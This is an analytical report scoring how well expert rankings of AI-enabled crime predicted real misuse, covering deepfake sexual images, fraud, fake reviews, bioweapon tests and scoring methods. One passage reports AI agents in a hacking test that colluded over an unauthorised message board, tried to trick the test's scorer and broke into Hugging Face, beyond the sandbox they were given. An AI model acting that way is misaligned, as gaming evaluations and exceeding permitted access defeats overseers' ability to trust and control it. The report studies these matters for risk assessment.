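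The most durable obstacle to attacks with driverless cars is that ordinary cars are a cheap substitute, and people will still be able to rent and drive them in 2034. Experts told ABC News, in an article on Good Morning America, that self-driving cars could in theory prevent rammings, presumably because the software would stop the car from hitting people. If most new cars had such software, an attacker would need an older car or a way to defeat the software, and would lose the main alternative to a driverless attack. But older cars stay on the road for many years, so this is unlikely to change much by 2034.

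### Codes for the four crimes

| Crime | Extent | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | None | Not yet |
| Autonomous attack drones | None | Not yet |
| Military robots in criminal hands | None | Not yet |
| Burglar bots | None | Not yet |

The codes for vehicles and burglar bots are the most reliable, because they do not depend on how much autonomy a machine needs to qualify. The code for attack drones excludes attacks by armies at war and attacks with piloted drones. Including piloted drones would change the code to "repeated" and "early", but most of those attacks involve no AI in the sense the delegates meant. Including drones that fly to preset coordinates would also raise the coded extent.

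The code for military robots depends on how one classifies the Houthis and their drones. The Houthis are an armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen and that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation. They have attacked several countries with Iranian-designed long-range drones, most of which fly to preset coordinates. A coder who considered the Houthis terrorists and their drones military robots would choose "repeated". Here the Houthis count as one side in a war, and their drones as guided weapons that lack the onboard judgement the delegates feared.

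## Sexual images, stalking and other harms rated low or left out

The UCL list has no entry for fake sexual images, although they were already the most common use of deepfakes when the ranking was published. The paper does mention blackmail with deepfakes, the hiding of pornographic material from police software, and sexual gratification as a motive for crime. Delegates could have placed a fake nude under impersonation, which ranked first, or under stalking, which ranked near the bottom, so we cannot tell from the ranking where they would have put a separate entry.

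### Evidence available by 2020

None of the 19 scenarios that Brundage and colleagues described concerns sexual images. Their report appeared in February 2018, the same month that the discussion site Reddit banned what it called "fake porn". In 2020, Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol traced deepfakes to the scandal over fake videos of famous women that led to this ban, and listed sexual images of minors among future uses. They also observed that governments were discussing regulation mostly because they feared interference in politics. A Canadian agency, for example, had warned that deepfakes could discredit politicians.

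The best count from the period is in *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), by Deeptrace, a Dutch company that sold deepfake detection. It reported 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as seven months earlier, and classed 96% of them as pornography made without consent. The other videos, fewer than 600, included political fakes, satire and film clips. All the people shown in the pornographic videos were women, and four websites devoted to such videos had drawn more than 134 million views.

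Deeptrace published the count in September 2019, seven months after the UCL workshop and eleven months before the paper. The delegates could already have known about the problem, because face-swapped pornography had been in the news since late 2017. In 2018 someone circulated a fake sexual video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub to punish her for her work, and that December the actress Scarlett Johansson spoke publicly about the fakes made of her. Most of the crimes on the UCL list had no recorded cases by then.

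The count was a limited guide to what followed. It covered only publicly available videos, so it missed pictures that people shared privately, and it didn't measure how much harm the videos did. Most of the women in the videos were actresses or musicians. A careful reader in 2019 could have concluded that fake sexual images were the main misuse of deepfakes, but not that schoolchildren would soon make them of one another.

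### From celebrities to acquaintances

The first face-swapping software needed many pictures of the target and hours of computing. In June 2019 an app called DeepNude needed only one photograph of a clothed woman to make a fake nude. Its maker withdrew it within days, but copies kept circulating. Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity, reported in October 2020 that users of a similar tool on the messaging service Telegram had publicly shared fake nudes of about 105,000 women. In a poll of the tool's users, 63% said they were mainly interested in women they knew in real life.

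South Korean police recorded 156 deepfake sex crimes in 2021 and more than 800 in the first nine months of 2024. In most of them, both the victims and the offenders were teenagers. Part of the rise must reflect publicity, because in August 2024 a newspaper exposed a network of Telegram groups, one of which reportedly had about 220,000 members. A month later, parliament made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes.

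Surveys find many more victims than the police do. Umbach and colleagues (2024) questioned more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 2.2% said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a fake sexual image of them. Some of these respondents may have been thinking of ordinary photo editing. Other respondents will have been victims without knowing it, for example if a colleague made a fake nude of them and never shared it.

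In January 2024, one post with fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift drew more than 45 million views on X before the platform removed it.

Authorities have begun to pursue suppliers as well as users. In September 2026 the Manhattan district attorney announced that his office had seized twelve websites hosting such images, the largest seizure of its kind so far. Operators can often reopen under another address, so it is too early to tell how much difference the seizure will make.

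### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British hotline that finds sexual images of children online and has them removed. According to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), the IWF began monitoring AI material in early 2023. That autumn its analysts found more than 20,000 AI-made images posted to one dark-web forum in a month, and judged nearly 3,000 of them illegal under British law.

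The newest figures, reported by Pandey (2026) in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, show that the IWF confirmed 6,310 realistic AI-made still images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex, and most of the children looked between seven and 13. Some were under two, according to the foundation's announcement (IWF, 2026).

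The annual counts have risen less steadily than the headlines suggest. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 images and videos for 2025, 14% more than the year before. That implies about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them still images, because analysts found only 13 AI videos that year. They found 3,443 in 2025, the increase reported in IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026). If the counts are comparable, still images fell by about a third in 2025, and the increase in the first half of 2026 was partly a recovery. The figures also depend on where analysts look, because one large forum can supply thousands of images.

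Some larger numbers are misleading. The American hotline linked 67,000 reports to generative AI in 2024 and received more than a million with an AI connection in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the great majority came from Amazon, which had been screening data gathered to train its models. Amazon had mostly found copies of known photographs of abuse, so the fifteenfold rise in reports does not mean that AI-made images rose fifteenfold.

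Offenders make AI abuse images from photographs of real children, including past victims of abuse, and the images harm a child even if no abuser ever touched them. In July 2024, Europol warned that AI images make it harder to identify real victims and the people who abuse them, according to DW's *Europol warns of rise in AI child abuse imagery* (2024). Investigators may spend days looking for a child who does not exist. Extortionists can also threaten people with fakes of real children.

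### Classmates as offenders

In 2023 boys in a town in southern Spain used an app to make fake nudes of at least 20 local girls, the youngest aged 11. Students at a high school in New Jersey did the same with photos from their classmates' social media. Surveys soon suggested that such cases were more common than they had seemed.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group in Washington, surveyed American high school students and found that 15% knew of a sexual deepfake in the 2023–24 school year that showed someone connected with their school. Hundreds of students can hear about one picture, so this figure doesn't measure how many were victims. The child-safety organisation Thorn asked 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 about their own experience. In its survey, published in 2025, about one teenager in 17 said they had been a victim, and 2% of all respondents admitted making such an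 image.

The widest estimate comes from UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, which estimated in February 2026 that someone had turned pictures of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexual deepfakes in the past year. UNICEF scaled up the figure from children's survey answers, and children cannot always tell AI from other editing. If nine in ten were mistaken, there would still be 120,000 victims.

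Few of these children contact a hotline. British children can use a service called Report Remove to have intimate pictures of themselves blocked. In the first half of 2026 they sent it 420 reports about images they believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). The count includes pictures altered without AI.

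### Grok in early 2026

Until the end of 2025, someone who wanted a fake nude usually had to find a specialised app or website. Then X users found that Grok, the platform's chatbot, would undress people in photographs on request, often in a public reply below the original picture. One analysis estimated that Grok made 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour over 24 hours in early January 2026. In a separate analysis of 20,000 Grok images from the last week of December, 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger in bikinis or transparent clothing.

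Many of these pictures would not meet a legal definition of abuse material, so they cannot simply be added to the IWF's counts. They were still made without the women's consent, and strangers and acquaintances could see them immediately. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in several countries opened inquiries. xAI first restricted the image tool to paying customers, then announced in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

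The UCL organisers counted a crime as easy to stop if a large company could block it unobtrusively. The Grok episode met that test because one company controlled the model and needed only to refuse the requests. Images made with downloaded software are much harder to stop because no company handles the requests.

### Stalking

There is less evidence on stalking than on any other crime on the UCL list. Police record who was stalked, and perhaps how, but not whether the offender's software used AI. The usual tools, such as spyware on a partner's phone or a tracking tag hidden in a car, do not need AI. If a stalker asks a chatbot where a photograph was taken, this leaves no trace that the victim could find.

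The few well-documented cases look different from the monitoring the delegates had in mind. A man in Massachusetts who had harassed a university professor for years gave her personal details and home address to public chatbots, which posed as her, had sexual conversations with strangers and invited them to her house. He admitted this in court in 2025. The AI let him get other people to frighten her without writing to each of them himself, but it did not help him watch her.

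Fear of AI-enabled stalking is better documented than the stalking itself. *Perceived risk of victimisation by artificial intelligence enabled crimes*, based on a national survey of Australians, found that half of respondents worried about AI harming them or about becoming victims of AI-enabled crime. Nearly one in five expected it to happen within twelve months. Being tracked using AI was among their greatest concerns. These fears may be justified, but the survey does not show how many stalkers use AI.

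Fake nudes made by former partners are better treated as a separate harm than as stalking, which the delegates defined mainly as monitoring. The stalking entry also covered domestic abuse, though, and if every such fake counted under it, the crime would be common.

### Fake reviews

AI has clearly made fake reviews easier to write, as the delegates expected. By spring 2023, shoppers were finding Amazon product reviews that began with a chatbot's standard apology that it was an AI language model.

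The Transparency Company, which investigates fake reviews for clients, analysed 73 million reviews of American home, legal and medical services in 2024. It judged about 14% likely to be fake and was highly confident that AI had written at least part of 2.3 million. The two groups overlap only partly, because an honest customer may ask a chatbot to tidy up a review. But if only 10% of these AI-assisted reviews were fake, and each campaign used 100 of them, the sample would contain 2,300 campaigns.

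Regulators have found it difficult to act against tools that can write fake reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold a writing assistant, of letting subscribers produce reviews with invented details, and some subscribers had generated tens of thousands. Critics said the agency had not shown that anyone posted the reviews, and the FTC set aside its order against the company in December 2025. The agency had separately banned buying and selling fake reviews, whether people or machines write them.

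Little evidence contradicts the low harm rating for fake reviews. A fake review of a garlic press costs the buyer a few dollars. One of a surgeon or a lawyer could do far more harm, but the available counts do not measure how often customers relied on fake reviews.

### Forged songs and books

The delegates ranked forgery last mainly because they were thinking of paintings. They have been right about paintings so far, since no auction house is publicly known to have sold an AI-designed painting as the work of a famous artist.

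Their definition also included music, though, and a song file has no physical material to examine. In 2023 a seller passed off software-generated songs as leaked recordings by the singer Frank Ocean and sold them to collectors for about C$13,000. Two years later the English folk singer Emily Portman found an album she had never recorded under her name on streaming services. Other musicians reported the same, and a fake song appeared on the official page of Blaze Foley, a country singer who died in 1989.

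The same thing happened with books. In August 2023 Jane Friedman, an American writer on publishing, found several titles on Amazon under her name that she believed a chatbot had written. Amazon was also selling travel guides credited to writers who apparently did not exist and whose portraits were AI-made. The forgers didn't need to fool an expert, because they were selling cheap files through shops that checked very little.

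Some of the largest frauds with machine-made music rely on fake listeners rather than a false author. In September 2024 US prosecutors accused a man in North Carolina of uploading hundreds of thousands of AI-made songs and using bots to play them billions of times, earning more than $10 million in royalties. The streaming company Deezer later estimated that up to 85% of plays of fully AI-made tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. The delegates did not rate this crime, which would have scored higher on profit than the forged paintings.

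### Snake oil

Fraudulent AI products were common before the chatbots arrived. Mirror Trading International, a South African company, told investors that an AI program traded currencies for them. According to the US derivatives regulator, the company took in more than $1.7 billion in bitcoin between 2018 and 2021, from at least 23,000 people in the United States and many more elsewhere, and hardly traded.

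Later cases involved better-informed buyers. In March 2024 two investment advisers paid a total of $400,000 to settle the first American cases over false claims that they used AI. In April 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of the shopping app Nate with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million for software that supposedly completed purchases by itself, but according to the indictment, workers in the Philippines made them by hand.

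The delegates were right that this crime was easy and could pay well, but they seem to have been too hopeful about education and routine checks, since the alleged victims included professional investors who had every reason to check. A working AI product is hard to tell from a demonstration run by people unless the seller lets outsiders inspect its systems. The public's growing belief in AI has probably also helped fraudulent sellers, because a claim that sounded absurd in 2019 may now be true of a competitor's product.

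### Job applicants with false identities

None of the exercises from around 2020 gave much attention to people who use AI to get hired. The best documented offenders are North Korean computer workers who take remote jobs abroad to earn money for their government. An applicant borrows or steals an identity, uses software to write a CV and alter a photograph, and may change his face or voice during the interview. An accomplice in the employer's country receives the company laptop and keeps it online, so the worker appears to be based there.

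In June 2025 the US Justice Department said that such workers had found jobs at more than 100 American companies. The security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 cases in one year. The scheme is older than generative AI, and not every case involves AI, but AI has removed one of its main limits, which was that North Korea had to train people for years to do this work. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that some of the workers using its Claude model seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without it.

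The delegates' impersonation entry fits a job applicant who uses a real person's face in an interview, but it doesn't fit well when someone gets hired under an invented identity and then does the job for months. In that case, the employer may lose data or break sanctions law without any sudden theft that would reveal the fraud.

### Biological weapons

No biological attack using AI assistance has been publicly confirmed. The soldier in Las Vegas asked a chatbot about ordinary explosives, and federal officials say the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 did too. These cases show that some violent people turn to chatbots for advice, but explosives are far easier to make than a weapon from a virus or bacterium.

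The concern is based on how models perform in tests. In a test of practical virology laboratory problems published in April 2025, expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. Within months, Anthropic and OpenAI each applied stricter safeguards to new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

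The research group Active Site tested whether AI models help people do laboratory work, rather than just answer questions about it. The test involved 153 people with little laboratory experience. Half could use AI models from mid-2025, and half could use only the internet. After eight weeks, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the other group had completed the core set of tasks, so the models gave no measurable advantage. The AI group did do better on several individual steps, such as growing cells. So few people completed the set that the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and newer models may help more.

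A 2019 list that left out this threat has therefore missed no recorded attacks. It may still have missed an important risk, because past cases are a poor guide to rare, very severe events, and a single successful attack could kill more people than all the crimes on the list combined.

### Harm without a human attacker

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test run by OpenAI. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' activity. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings they published in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason they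 gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The break-in would have been a serious crime if people had planned it, but it falls outside misuse because nobody did. OpenAI wanted the agents to attack practice targets inside a closed test, and nobody directed them at Hugging Face or stood to gain from the result. Greenblatt notes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI may have been careless, which is a matter of safety and legal liability.

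It would be unfair to count this as a miss for exercises that asked about criminals and other attackers. But their scope leaves a gap for anyone who reads a misuse ranking as a list of everything AI might do to them. The owner of a hacked server suffers much the same damage whether or not a person is behind the attack, and may not know which it is in the first hours.

### Codes for ranked crimes and omitted harms

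The first table covers crimes on the UCL list, which can count towards a score for the ranking.

| Ranked crime | UCL tier | Extent | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake oil | Medium | Widespread | Early (by 2021) |
| AI-authored fake reviews | Low | Widespread | Middle (2022 to 2023) |
| AI-assisted stalking | Low | Isolated | Not yet |
| Forgery | Low | Repeated | Late (2024 to 2026) |

Snake oil is coded as early because the losses from Mirror Trading International alone were large enough for "widespread" by 2021. If misuse had to involve working AI, the crime would be left out. The code for fake reviews relies on a company that profits from finding them. However, that company sampled public reviews, while the firms that sell identity checks sampled attacks on their own products. Forgery would move to "middle" if each of the fake guidebooks of 2023 counted as a case. The code for stalking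 is little more than a guess.

The second table lists harms that have no rank and so cannot enter a rank correlation.

| Omitted harm | Extent | Arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual images of adults | Widespread | Early (by 2021) |
| AI-made sexual images of children | Widespread | Middle (2022 to 2023) |
| Job applicants with false identities | Repeated | Late (2024 to 2026) |
| Biological weapons made with AI help | None | Not yet |

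The code for sexual images of adults is among the best supported in either table, because the Telegram tool alone had about 105,000 victims by 2020. False job applicants might belong in the middle period, because the FBI mentioned complaints about deepfakes in remote interviews as early as June 2022, though it didn't say how many.

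## How well the rankings did overall

The UCL ranking did little better than a random order at predicting how common each crime would be by December 2026. It scores 0.04 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 is the average for a random order. The delegates were right about the top two crimes, but without those two the score would be −0.16. Achievability, one of their four criteria, predicted events much better than the ranking as a whole.

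### The twenty codes

The tiers in the table are UCL's. The codes for extent and arrival are this report's own.

| Crime | Tier | Extent | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio/video impersonation | High | Widespread | Middle |
| Tailored phishing | High | Widespread | Middle |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | None | Not yet |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | Isolated | Not yet |
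| Large-scale blackmail | High | Isolated | Not yet |
| AI-authored fake news | High | Repeated | Late |
| Military robots | Medium | None | Not yet |
| Snake oil | Medium | Widespread | Early |
| Data poisoning | Medium | Isolated | Not yet |
| Learning-based cyberattacks | Medium | Repeated | Late |
| Autonomous attack drones | Medium | None | Not yet |
| Online eviction | Medium | Isolated | Not yet |
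| Tricking face recognition | Medium | Repeated | Middle |
| Market bombing | Medium | None | Not yet |
| Bias exploitation | Low | Repeated | Early |
| Burglar bots | Low | None | Not yet |
| Evading AI detection | Low | Isolated | Not yet |
| AI-authored fake reviews | Low | Widespread | Middle |
| AI-assisted stalking | Low | Isolated | Not yet |
| Forgery | Low | Repeated | Late |

Impersonation has the code for fraud, because the delegates treated fraud and political fakes as one crime and fraud is the more common form.

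Nobody has repeated this coding independently, and a second coder would surely change some of it. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a project that catalogues AI risks, gives an idea of how much coders can differ. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified the same ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of the harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI law, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Counting cases takes less judgement than rating harm, but coders still need a lot of judgement to decide what counts as a case.

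### Kendall's rank correlation

Kendall's rank correlation compares two orderings pair by pair. Suppose experts rank five threats from 1 to 5, and the threats' actual order, from most to least common, is 1, 5, 2, 4, 3. The orderings agree on six of the ten pairs, because threat 1 stays ahead of the other four and threat 2 stays ahead of 3 and 4. They disagree on the other four pairs, because threat 5 moved ahead of 2, 3 and 4, and threat 4 moved ahead of 3. The score is (6 − 4) / 10 = 0.2.

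The UCL ranking has three tiers and the extent code has four values, so many pairs are ties. A version of the measure called tau-b allows for this. SciPy, a library of scientific software, gives the formula as:

tau-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T) × (P + Q + U))

P is the number of pairs on which the orderings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. T is the number of pairs tied only in the first ordering, and U is the number tied only in the second. Pairs tied in both orderings are not counted.

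### The score

Twenty crimes make 190 pairs. In 58 of these, both crimes are in the same tier, so the tiers don't predict which will be more common. That leaves 132 pairs.

| Tiers compared | Higher-ranked crime more common | Lower-ranked crime more common | Same extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and medium | 25 | 12 | 11 |
| High and low | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Medium and low | 13 | 23 | 12 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 32 |

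Nine of the 58 pairs within a tier also have the same extent, so T is 49 and U is 32. The score is therefore (53 − 47) / √(149 × 132) = 6 / 140.2 = 0.04.

A random ranking would score between −0.2 and 0.2 about two times in three, so 0.04 is indistinguishable from chance. But with only twenty crimes, a score would have to reach about 0.4 to be unlikely by luck alone, so the delegates may have had modest skill that this method cannot detect. Using the eight levels of UCL's chart instead of the three tiers raises the score only to 0.07, and comparing the tiers with arrival instead of extent gives −0.03.

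The high tier had some predictive value. Its crimes became more common than lower-ranked ones in 40 pairs and less common in 24. The order of the medium and low tiers was wrong more often than right, as low-tier crimes became more common than medium-tier ones in 23 pairs and less common in 13.

Extent measures only how common a crime is, while the delegates ranked crimes by severity. The comparison is therefore unfair to them on bias exploitation and fake reviews, which they ranked low because they expected little damage. Leaving out these two crimes raises the score to 0.20, which could still easily arise by chance.

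The forecast period also has more than seven years left. If attacks with driverless vehicles and attacks on AI-controlled systems both became "repeated" by 2034 and nothing else changed, the score would rise to 0.22.

### Chance and a 2019 baseline

Two of the six high-tier crimes became widespread, as did four of all twenty crimes on the list. Six crimes picked at random from the list would include 1.2 widespread ones on average (6 × 4/20), and at least two about one time in three. The list also left out two widespread harms, fake sexual images of adults and of children, so the high tier contains two of the six harms this report codes as widespread.

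An expert ranking should beat a baseline, which is a simple rival method. One baseline that needs almost no expertise is to rank first whatever people were already doing when the delegates met in February 2019. By then people were manipulating search rankings (bias exploitation), selling fake AI products (snake oil), trying to mislead Gmail's spam filter (data poisoning) and making mass false complaints to social media platforms (online eviction). A ranking with those four crimes first and the other sixteen tied behind them scores 0.15.

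The baseline therefore did slightly better than the experts, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The baseline also benefits from hindsight, since its four crimes were chosen in 2026. It would have missed phishing, and it doesn't rank the other sixteen crimes.

The baseline's score depends a good deal on its date. The first known fraud with a cloned voice took place in March 2019. A baseline that included impersonation would score 0.29, but few people would have included it at the time. Verdict, a technology news site, still described deepfakes as more of an abstract concern than a feature of real crime when it covered the UCL ranking.

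### Achievability and arrival

The paper's text records how achievable the delegates thought twelve of the crimes were. If they judged this well, the crimes they thought achievable should have appeared first.

| Stated achievability | Arrived by December 2026 | Not yet |
|---|---|---|
| High or above average | Impersonation, tailored phishing, fake news, snake oil | Driverless vehicles as weapons |
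| Low or doubtful | Learning-based cyberattacks, forgery | Disrupting AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail, data poisoning, market bombing, evading AI detection |

Four of the five crimes in the first row have arrived, compared with two of the seven in the second, and those two arrived late. Achievability and arrival put 26 pairs of crimes in the same order and only two in the opposite order, for a score of 0.59. Assigning the same ratings to the twelve crimes at random would produce a score this high about 3 times in 100. The tiers score only 0.04 against arrival for the same twelve crimes.

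This is the best evidence that the delegates could predict anything, but it has weaknesses. The ratings are verbal descriptions, which a reader has to sort into high and low. The score leaves out eight crimes, including three that have since happened: bias exploitation, fake reviews and tricking face recognition. Snake oil was easy to predict because it needs no working technology, although the score is still 0.54 without it.

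### Disputed codes

For some crimes, the code depends more on what the crime's name covers than on the evidence. The table shows the most disputed example from each tier.

| Crime | Code used | Alternative code | Score with this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale blackmail | Isolated | Repeated, if extortion with fabricated sexual images counts | 0.10 |
| Military robots | None | Repeated, if the Houthis' drones count | 0.05 |
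| AI-assisted stalking | Isolated | Widespread, if fake nudes made by former partners count | −0.05 |

Across all combinations of these changes, the score ranges from −0.06 to 0.11. Even if a coder tried to help the delegates by coding blackmail, military robots and attack drones as "repeated" and fake news as "widespread", the score would rise only to 0.19.

### Dated forecasts and the ranking for organisations

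The other exercises produced too few comparable forecasts for a rank correlation, but some of their predictions can be marked as hits or misses.

| Forecast | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hat poll: a "high possibility" of attacks with AI | To July 2018 | Miss |
| Deepfake bet: a fake video disrupts a campaign | To end of 2018 | Miss |
| Brundage and colleagues: new threats, such as imitated voices | To February 2023 | Hit |
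| Brundage and colleagues: existing threats expand | To February 2023 | Mostly came later |
| Brundage and colleagues: the typical attack changes | To February 2023 | Miss |
| Mirsky and colleagues: more phishing calls with cloned voices | "Next few years" from 2021 | Hit |
| Mirsky and colleagues: many organisations attacked at once | "Next few years" from 2021 | Hit, but late |
| Mirsky and colleagues: no attacks without human supervision | "Near future" from 2021 | Hit for at least four years |

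The predictions that were wrong were all wrong because they were too early, and the most cautious forecast held up well. Brundage and colleagues' forecast was not independent of the Black Hat poll, which they cited as a sign that experts expected AI attacks soon.

Mirsky and colleagues also expected AI to help attackers most in the first steps of an attack. By the end of 2025, research prototypes and real attackers were also using AI for later steps, so this forecast was right for about as long as the one about supervision.

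Of the four threats that Mirsky's respondents ranked highest in 2021, impersonation and tailored phishing became widespread, and biometric spoofing has happened at least repeatedly. The fourth, the theft of AI models, is not coded in this report. Among the broader categories, social engineering is a clear hit. Exploit development, which they ranked first, looks like a late and partial hit, since AI now finds weak points during some attacks. Information gathering is hard to judge because looking up a victim leaves few traces.

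At the low end of the ranking, respondents saw little benefit in using AI to scan networks, because scanning risks detection. In 2026, Google described automated attackers that operated faster at the risk of being detected.

### Comparisons with incident databases

Rao and colleagues ran a different kind of test. They compared how 967 risks that researchers had named in 43 earlier lists and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database were distributed across the same seven categories.

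| Category | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 18% | 4% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. Rao and colleagues concluded that both researchers and developers neglected malicious use and misinformation. Only 4% of the risks in developers' model documentation concerned malicious use. Misinformation accounted for 10%, a larger share than researchers gave it.

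The five-point gap for malicious use is weak support for that conclusion. Sampling error alone means the true gap could be anywhere from about one to nine points. Also, people sorted the researchers' risks by hand, while a language model sorted the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tried the model on the hand-sorted risks, it moved 32 of them, about 3% of the total, into malicious use from other categories. If it did the same with the incidents and missed few genuine cases, this would explain more than half of the gap. Rao and colleagues say that many of these differences were not really errors, because the categories overlap.

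Unlike the UCL score, the comparison sets misuse against accidents and bias, so it cannot show whether experts put the misuse threats in the right order. Most of the 43 lists give no likelihoods for the risks they include, and many date from after 2020. The incidents come from news reports, which are slow to pick up gradual harms such as job losses, so some of the researchers' other concerns may yet prove justified.

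Misuse has become more prominent in the records since January 2025, when Rao's team collected its data and discrimination and system failures each accounted for more incidents than malicious use. The AI Incident Database has since listed 283 incidents under malicious use, 261 under system failures and 219 under discrimination. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which analyses the same database, the vast majority of the malicious cases involve fraud, scams or manipulation. *RiskNet* (2026), a dataset built from news reports, instead puts more incidents under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (18%) than under fraud and manipulation (12%). Which kind of misuse appears most common therefore depends partly on who collects the reports.

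A closer parallel to the UCL test comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks. About 29 practitioners ranked the security risks in language-model software, and *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compared their ranking with 6,639 incident records. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa (where 0 again means chance and 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Hidden instructions to chatbots ranked first among practitioners but twelfth in the incident data, while misinformation ranked thirteenth among practitioners but second in the incident data.

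Lambros and Wilson help lead the project that publishes the list, so they had little reason to look for a poor result. But about 95% of their records come from databases of software flaws, which can include flaws nobody has exploited. Their test therefore partly compares what practitioners fear with what programmers report. Like the UCL score, it is too imprecise to distinguish weak agreement from none.

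## Why the rankings went wrong where they did

The UCL ranking's score would rise from 0.04 to 0.35 if just two crimes, driverless vehicles and fake reviews, swapped places between the high and low tiers. The ranking also had no entry for fake sexual images, an error the score doesn't measure. Seven causes could help explain these and the other errors, though none explains all of them.

### Recent news

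People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) played people recorded lists of 39 names, each with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 listeners who compared the two groups, 80 wrongly thought the famous group was larger.

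Research on perceived risk has found something similar. In *Judged frequency of lethal events*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how often various causes of death occur. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also judged some causes to be more common than others that were just as frequent, which the team attributed partly to how often people heard about them and how memorable they were. Later research has found only limited support for the popular idea that such errors match news coverage.

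Several threats were easy to recall when the UCL delegates met. The organisers' paper mentions vehicle attacks in Nice, Berlin, London, Barcelona and New York in 2016 and 2017. Reports of drones had closed Gatwick Airport, near London, in December 2018, and the story about GPT-2 broke during the workshop. The organisers acknowledged that current events had clearly shaped the discussions and the ranking, at least in part. They also thought some of the delegates' concerns might prove "transient or parochial".

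The vehicle attacks probably helped to put driverless vehicles near the top of the ranking. People have continued to ram crowds since then, but the delegates were wrong to expect attackers to switch to driverless cars when ordinary ones already worked.

The other two stories seem to have distorted the rankings less. The Gatwick closure was more recent than the Nice attack, yet the delegates put attack drones in the medium tier. GPT-2 made AI-written fake news look achievable, which proved correct. Recent news also doesn't explain why fake sexual images had no entry, since Scarlett Johansson spoke publicly about the fakes made of her in the same month that Gatwick closed.

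### Harm to individuals

The organisers noticed that delegates usually rated severe harm to one person below harm to many people, even when the wider harm was milder or vaguer. That preference was partly a value judgement, which events cannot refute, but it also rested on a factual belief that stalking and other personal abuse could not be carried out at scale.

The delegates seem to have thought of scale as one criminal reaching many victims, as in phishing. But fake nudes spread because a few developers made tools that a great many people used on someone they knew, so the abuse could reach many victims even if each user targeted only one.

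The organisers had explained in their briefing, in general terms, that criminals can copy, share and sell digital techniques, so people without technical skill can buy crime as a service. If the delegates had applied this to personal abuse, they might have rated it differently.

The same preference for large-scale harm explains the low rank of fake reviews, because delegates considered the harm from a single campaign. If one campaign costs shoppers $2,000 in total, fifty thousand campaigns would cost them $100 million, about four times what Arup lost in the Hong Kong video-call fraud. Forgery came last because delegates also doubted that it would work.

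### The scoring formula

Many organisations rank risks with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood categories on one side and severity categories on the other. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. If the more severe hazards are also rarer, a matrix can do worse than chance.

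Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the second problem with a grid of four cells. Suppose likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the two numbers add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with a severity of 0.7 and a likelihood of 0.05 has one high value, so it goes into a "medium" cell, and its risk (severity times likelihood) is 0.035. A hazard with values of 0.4 and 0.35 has no high value, so it goes into the "low" cell, although its risk is 0.14, four times as much.

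Such reversals may be less common in practice. When Vatanpour and her co-authors built a matrix for twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread, the "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risks, but every "medium" risk was larger than every "low" one. They found a reversal only when they added invented hazards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), however, describes illogical rankings from both real use and artificial examples.

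The UCL formula combined averaged scores and sorted the crimes into levels only at the end, so it is not a matrix. Its main weakness is that it added achievability and defeatability with equal weight. A crime that is very hard to stop can therefore rank high even if few criminals could commit it, although the difficulty of stopping a crime matters only once someone can attempt it.

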